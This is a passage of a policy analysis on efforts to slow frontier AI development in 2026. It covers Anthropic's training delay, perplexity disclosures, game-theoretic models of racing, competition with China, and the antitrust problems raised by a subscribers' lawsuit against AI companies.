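The last row comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The paper also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its result does not independently support Lifland's. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the longer wait would gain much less time than the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

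Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could lose customers by releasing later, even if its research hardly slows. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, so the rise may have had other causes.

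### A first exchange of figures on speed

OpenAI and Anthropic have also begun to publish a measure of their progress called perplexity, which scores how badly a model predicts text. A lower score usually means a more capable model. Around the start of December, Pachocki published a graph of OpenAI's pretraining results. He proposed that developers commit to common limits, based partly on perplexity, until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to go further. On 4 December Anthropic published its own relative figures, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*.

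One company disclosed something and its rival responded in kind, much as a tit-for-tat player would. But publishing a score is a smaller concession than accepting a limit on it, and a limit on perplexity would be imperfect. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements made after pretraining. Companies could also manipulate it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text worse and so look weaker than it was. The paper supports the proposal as one measure among several.

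### Who gains from a slowdown

Critics pointed out that the call came from the leading AI company. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is sincere but thinks it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market debut. Anthropic went public in November.

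A limit that binds everyone tends to keep the leader in front. But a leader that slows down while its rivals remain free to train risks its lead, and Anthropic's later delay carried this risk. Two of the essay's endorsers, Altman and Musk, run companies that were behind Anthropic by Karpf's account. They may have seen some benefit in slowing the leader, or they may just have been responding to the same political pressure. Accepting a binding limit would be much harder for a follower than agreeing with an essay, because the follower would have to give up its chance of catching up.

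David Sacks suspected regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them and often use those rules to keep competitors out. On the night of 12 September, he challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

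Amodei's November proposals include some protection against regulatory capture. He wants government agencies, or outside organisations they license, to test frontier models. He would also let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm even if they had followed the rules, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that wanted only to protect itself would be more likely to seek one weak national law and immunity from lawsuits. Capture remains a danger because the largest developers know most about the technology and can influence what the tests measure.

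Karpf fears that companies will capture the evaluators as well. He argues that bank supervisors have power because the government can punish banks, whereas Anthropic can withdraw access from evaluators it has invited. If evaluators earn much less than the engineers they work beside, they may hope for a job at the company. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

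METR's recent work is modest evidence against this. After Anthropic let it review internal data and interview staff, METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, an awkward finding for a company that had called for a slowdown. But Anthropic had already said that AI was speeding up its research, and METR has not yet had to accuse it publicly of breaking a promise. A law guaranteeing the evaluators' access would address much of Karpf's objection, and Amodei asked for one in his November essay.

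### China

Sacks also argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, and President Trump agreed. Trump told reporters in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead.

Amodei accepts that China limits how much democratic countries can slow down. He wrote in September that if they slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He estimates that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A slowdown confined to American companies could therefore provide at most a year, the low end of the "year or two" he wanted, and it would use up the whole lead. He supports talks with China and restrictions on exports of advanced chips, which could lengthen the lead.

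Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slowdown, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause American AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Opponents can reply that China might use the talks to catch up. Allowing this would be a serious mistake if the leading country decides the outcome, but a less serious one if both countries are likely to lose control of the AI they build.

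Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to share information on AI dangers, and in his November essay Amodei welcomed a new hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents. Neither step limits how fast either country develops AI. Even so, the objection about China has little force against the measures Anthropic itself has taken so far. If the training delay sets progress back two or three days, it uses up about 1% of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

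### Acting alone

Sacks's challenge raises the question of why a company that believes in slowing down does not do so. Anthropic answered that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*) but would not bring about the wider public deliberation the company wanted.

A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) put this argument in numbers. Suppose Anthropic believes that powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. In Anthropic's view, stopping alone would double the risk, from 20% to 40%. But OpenAI may believe the same about itself. Both companies would keep racing, even if both thought that slowing down together would raise the chance of success to 90%.

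A company can also slow down a little, as Anthropic has. Its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants the law to impose on everyone. A company that valued safety but feared falling behind its rivals would behave this way, so the short wait does not prove that Anthropic's concern is insincere. But it suggests that Anthropic will slow down much more only if its rivals have to do the same.

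Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have waited anyway. A third replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover for racing, somebody would blow the whistle. Embedded evaluators could settle these doubts if Anthropic let them publish what it had planned before the delay.

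### The race to the top

In Amodei's account, restraint spreads through a "race to the top". A leading company adopts a responsible practice and gains staff, customers or good publicity, and its rivals copy the practice to compete. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies "become much more interested".

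Unlike tit for tat, this does not require one developer to punish another. It resembles reputation-based cooperation, because the rewards come from third parties. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a firm that is careful alone gets 0 and its racing rival gets 5. Suppose recruits and customers worth *v* move from the racing firm to the careful one, so that the payoffs become *v* and 5 − *v*. If both firms are careful they still get 3 each, and if both race they get 1 each. There are three possibilities:

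- If *v* is below 1, racing is still dominant.
- If *v* is between 1 and 2, each firm prefers to do the opposite of its rival, so one is careful and the other races.
- If *v* is above 2, being careful is dominant and both firms do it.

The race to the top should therefore work best for practices that outsiders can see and that cost little. Altman matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators two and a half hours after Amodei published his essay, although political pressure may have mattered as much as competition for staff. Slowing down is a harder case. Some researchers would admire a firm for it, but others want to work on the most capable models, and customers may leave for a rival that has them, so *v* could be negative.

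The strategy also has a drawback, which Amodei acknowledges. A company has the most influence over its rivals when it is ahead, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and thinks that even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate. Amodei replies that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, when a company is behind, which weakens the case for staying ahead.

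A company that relies on pressure from employees and the public can also become its target. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. The training delay came 11 days after the protest. Anthropic may have been responding to its critics, which would fit the idea that a reputation for safety is worth making sacrifices for.

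### How these months compare with the models

The companies' behaviour fits the models' prediction that limits on speed are hard to sustain. They quickly promised access for evaluators and later exchanged some figures, but none accepted a shared limit on its pace. These voluntary steps fall far short of Gan's common rule, which would almost halt capability research.

OpenAI's pause resembles behaviour in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm that has moved slightly past the safety threshold stops until safety catches up. Neither the pause nor Anthropic's delay fits the one-off prisoner's dilemma, although both were small enough that the companies might have acted purely to protect themselves.

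The models make different predictions about what happens as the prize gets closer. Cooperation in a repeated game tends to break down near the last round, and that round may be close. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Yet company leaders became more willing to call for restraint during 2026. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a growing danger can make pacing worthwhile even for a selfish firm, which could explain the change. A sceptic could answer that only the leaders' statements changed, since the companies kept most of their research going.

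Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that rivals will slow down if one firm credibly commits to doing so. OpenAI's pause was too short to test this. Anthropic's delay is a better test, but its rivals had known about it for only five days by 5 December. They may also doubt that the delay is a commitment, since Anthropic can start training in January whenever it decides it is ready.

Twelve weeks is too little time to tell these explanations apart. Companies had planned many of their autumn releases before Amodei's essay, and the election, the accidents, the threat of new laws and Anthropic's stock market debut all affected the companies at the same time. No developer has yet promised its rivals to develop at a particular speed, so there is no evidence yet on whether developers would keep such a promise.

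## Antitrust law and agreements between AI developers

However, four customers claim in a lawsuit that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google have already agreed to slow down. The customers, who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, sued the companies in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September 2026, six days after the companies' leaders endorsed pacing. They accuse the companies of breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

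### The subscribers' lawsuit

The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* hope to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' endorsements as acceptance. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that they have no leaked emails or minutes and rely on public statements and press reports. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and the plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that they also allege a working group of company representatives has met regularly since July.

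Subscription prices have not risen, so the plaintiffs claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge". They argue that customers pay the same monthly fee for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They concede that the slowdown has not yet shown up in products. They want an order ending the alleged agreement and triple damages. If 100 million subscribers pay $240 a year and slower progress makes their subscriptions worth 5% less, they lose $1.2 billion a year. Triple damages would then be $3.6 billion for each year of losses. A court could make any one of the companies pay the whole amount.

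Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the companies' fear of disaster, saying that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety.

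By 3 October none of the companies had responded in court. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is scheduled for 23 December.

### Agreement and parallel conduct

The plaintiffs rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Section 1 requires an agreement, so a company acting alone cannot break it. Parallel conduct, in which several companies behave alike, is not enough to break it either, because each company may have its own reasons. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court therefore required plaintiffs to state facts that make an agreement plausible.

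An agreement does not have to be written, but the statements of 12 September contain few terms to agree to. None of the four executives accepted a limit on speed, so a judge could conclude that they only shared an opinion. The alleged working group would be stronger evidence of an agreement if its members discussed training plans or release dates, but they may have discussed only safety tests.

Because an agreement must be proved, firms have some freedom to reciprocate each other's restraint. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back by watching each other, without exchanging promises, and American courts generally do not count this as an agreement. Developers could therefore publish their progress and choose their own speeds in response to one another. Their legal position would be weaker if they had first agreed to publish the figures in order to slow down together. The common limits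 on perplexity that Jakub Pachocki proposed would probably require an agreement.

### When safety is no defence

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing and most agreements to limit output, as automatically illegal (*per se*), whatever the companies' reasons. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause could fall into this second group, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

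Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended a rule that stopped its members from competing on price by barring them from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, and that judges could not decide otherwise for one industry. It added that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

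Companies can still argue that cooperating on safety benefits competition by giving customers better products, but not that customers would be better off with less competition because competition itself is dangerous. The case for pacing depends heavily on the second argument. In Gan's model, for example, developers move too fast largely because each wants to beat the others.

Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never dealt with them. But the engineers also said they were protecting the public, since a collapsing bridge kills people who did not hire its designer. The developers would have to persuade a court that a much larger danger justifies a different rule.

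### Why the risk rises with each level

The legal risk depends on how directly the companies restrain competition. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a developer whose model fails a safety test pauses work on that model and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. The last three rows of the table list versions of this scheme.

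| | Effect on competition | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warning rivals about a jailbreak | Improves their products | Low, unless the firms also share prices or release plans |
| Common safety tests | Usually improves products, but can shut out rivals | Low to moderate |
| Each developer decides for itself when to pause | Reduces output without an agreement | Low |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | One firm's failed test can hold back the others | Substantial |
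| Developers agree to pause together | Limits output directly | High, possibly illegal *per se* |

Companies that share safety information can reduce their antitrust risk by controlling what they exchange, as the Frontier Model Forum does in its legal terms. In 2015, Congress exempted the sharing of information about cybersecurity threats from antitrust law. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that this exemption already covers some AI safety research, but recommends that Congress say so explicitly.

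Companies risk antitrust liability when they use safety standards against a competitor. In 1980 makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipes, which lost by four votes. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel makers could not escape antitrust liability for this. AI developers could do something similar by agreeing on tests so expensive that only the largest companies could afford them.

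The regular meetings on standards that companies promised in the White House accord could raise the same concern. President Trump's signature does not exempt them from antitrust law. In a 1940 case about petrol prices, the Supreme Court said that oil companies would not have been immune even if government officials had tacitly approved their scheme.

Felstead points out that commitments, notifications, verification and penalties make a joint pause more effective, but also help a plaintiff prove that the companies made an agreement. Economists use the same repeated games to study cartels, in which firms jointly hold back output, watch one another and punish cheats. A cartel and a pacing agreement can give the companies identical payoffs but affect everyone else differently. A court can measure the harm from a delayed product much more easily than the benefit of preventing a disaster.

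The threat of a lawsuit can also turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier stag hunt, mutual care was worth 3 to each firm and racing against a careful rival was worth 2. Suppose a successful joint slowdown brings each firm an expected legal cost of between 1 and 5, while a failed one brings none because customers have lost little. Mutual care is now worth less than 2, so each firm does better by racing whatever its rival does.

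### Ways to make cooperation safer

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a particular plan, or ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an advisory opinion. But neither document binds private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so a letter would not have prevented the subscribers from suing. The two agencies could also issue new guidelines on cooperation between competitors to replace those they withdrew in December 2024. They have opened a public inquiry into the subject, and several submissions asked them to protect AI safety work.

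The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a law on joint research, offers some protection against private lawsuits. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying projects and can limit damages to the actual loss. In the example above, the companies would owe $1.2 billion instead of $3.6 billion. The law also protects standards bodies, though not the companies that take part in them. It does not cover agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress extend it to restrictions that reduce a specific risk, provided they are temporary and open to review.

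The government could also run or authorise talks between the companies. In 2020 the federal emergency agency FEMA let competing medical suppliers plan together under its supervision and gave them a defence against antitrust lawsuits. Amodei asked for a less formal arrangement, in which the government would mediate "or at least enable" the discussions but officials would not need to take part. Without officials present, no one from the government could object if the companies began discussing prices instead of safety.

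The strongest protection would be a law requiring every developer to slow down under specified conditions. A company that obeys such a law is not conspiring with its rivals. The law would also stop a developer from gaining by racing while the others held back, which an antitrust exemption alone would not do. The mandatory waiting period Amodei proposed would work this way.

### The case against an exemption

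Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They propose a way for companies to hold safety talks without waiting for Congress, as an interim measure until Washington provides better leadership. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout makes the broader objection that AI companies are warning of catastrophe while asking for solutions that free them from existing laws, including the laws against collusion.

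In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using an agreement to share pollution-control technology as a way to delay installing it. The carmakers settled without a trial. AI developers could also profit from agreeing to slow down, because each could keep charging for its existing models while spending less on new ones. An outsider could not tell whether they had slowed down for safety or for profit.

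Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another warned that new technology could soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies can easily change their guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name its experts. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller likewise says that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

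### How Washington and the companies have responded

Some senators tried to create an antitrust exemption for AI developers before the September call. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bipartisan bill in July that would let developers share information about threats. Senators also sought to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). An exemption limited to threat information would protect the cooperation that carries the least legal risk, but would not permit a joint slowdown. Senator Josh Hawley opposes a broader exemption, and said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law.

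The Trump administration has been hostile too. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" implies that the companies want to keep competitors out. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A sincere company might still want both, since an exemption could let it act while Congress debated a law. Ferguson voted against withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024, so he is not opposed to all guidance.

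Altman said in September that OpenAI could start working with its rivals on safety without waiting for an exemption. Since the lawsuit, OpenAI and Anthropic have held back training only through separate decisions, but they still issued their joint warning about cryptography.

### An obstacle or an excuse

Antitrust law is an obstacle to a formal agreement on the speed of development. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise against signing one while Congress offers no protection and federal officials are suspicious. The law also weakens any agreement the companies make, because courts do not enforce illegal contracts. A developer that broke its word could refuse to pay the penalty it had promised, or sue to recover a deposit.

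Antitrust law is a poor excuse for failing to share warnings or agree on tests, since companies already do both. Competition is a better explanation than the law for why developers have done so little on their own, since each could lawfully adopt a longer waiting period, publish more about its progress or let evaluators report whether it had kept to its own limits.

The possible damages also look small beside the danger the companies describe. If the subscribers had a 20% chance of winning $3.6 billion, a company that expected to pay all of it would face an expected cost of $720 million, about four days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. Legal fees, lawsuits from business customers and possible criminal charges would add to this. Still, a company that thought a joint slowdown would prevent a catastrophe should at least ask for a review of a specific plan. The plan would have to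 specify how much each developer would slow down and who would verify it, so that rivals and regulators could judge its terms.
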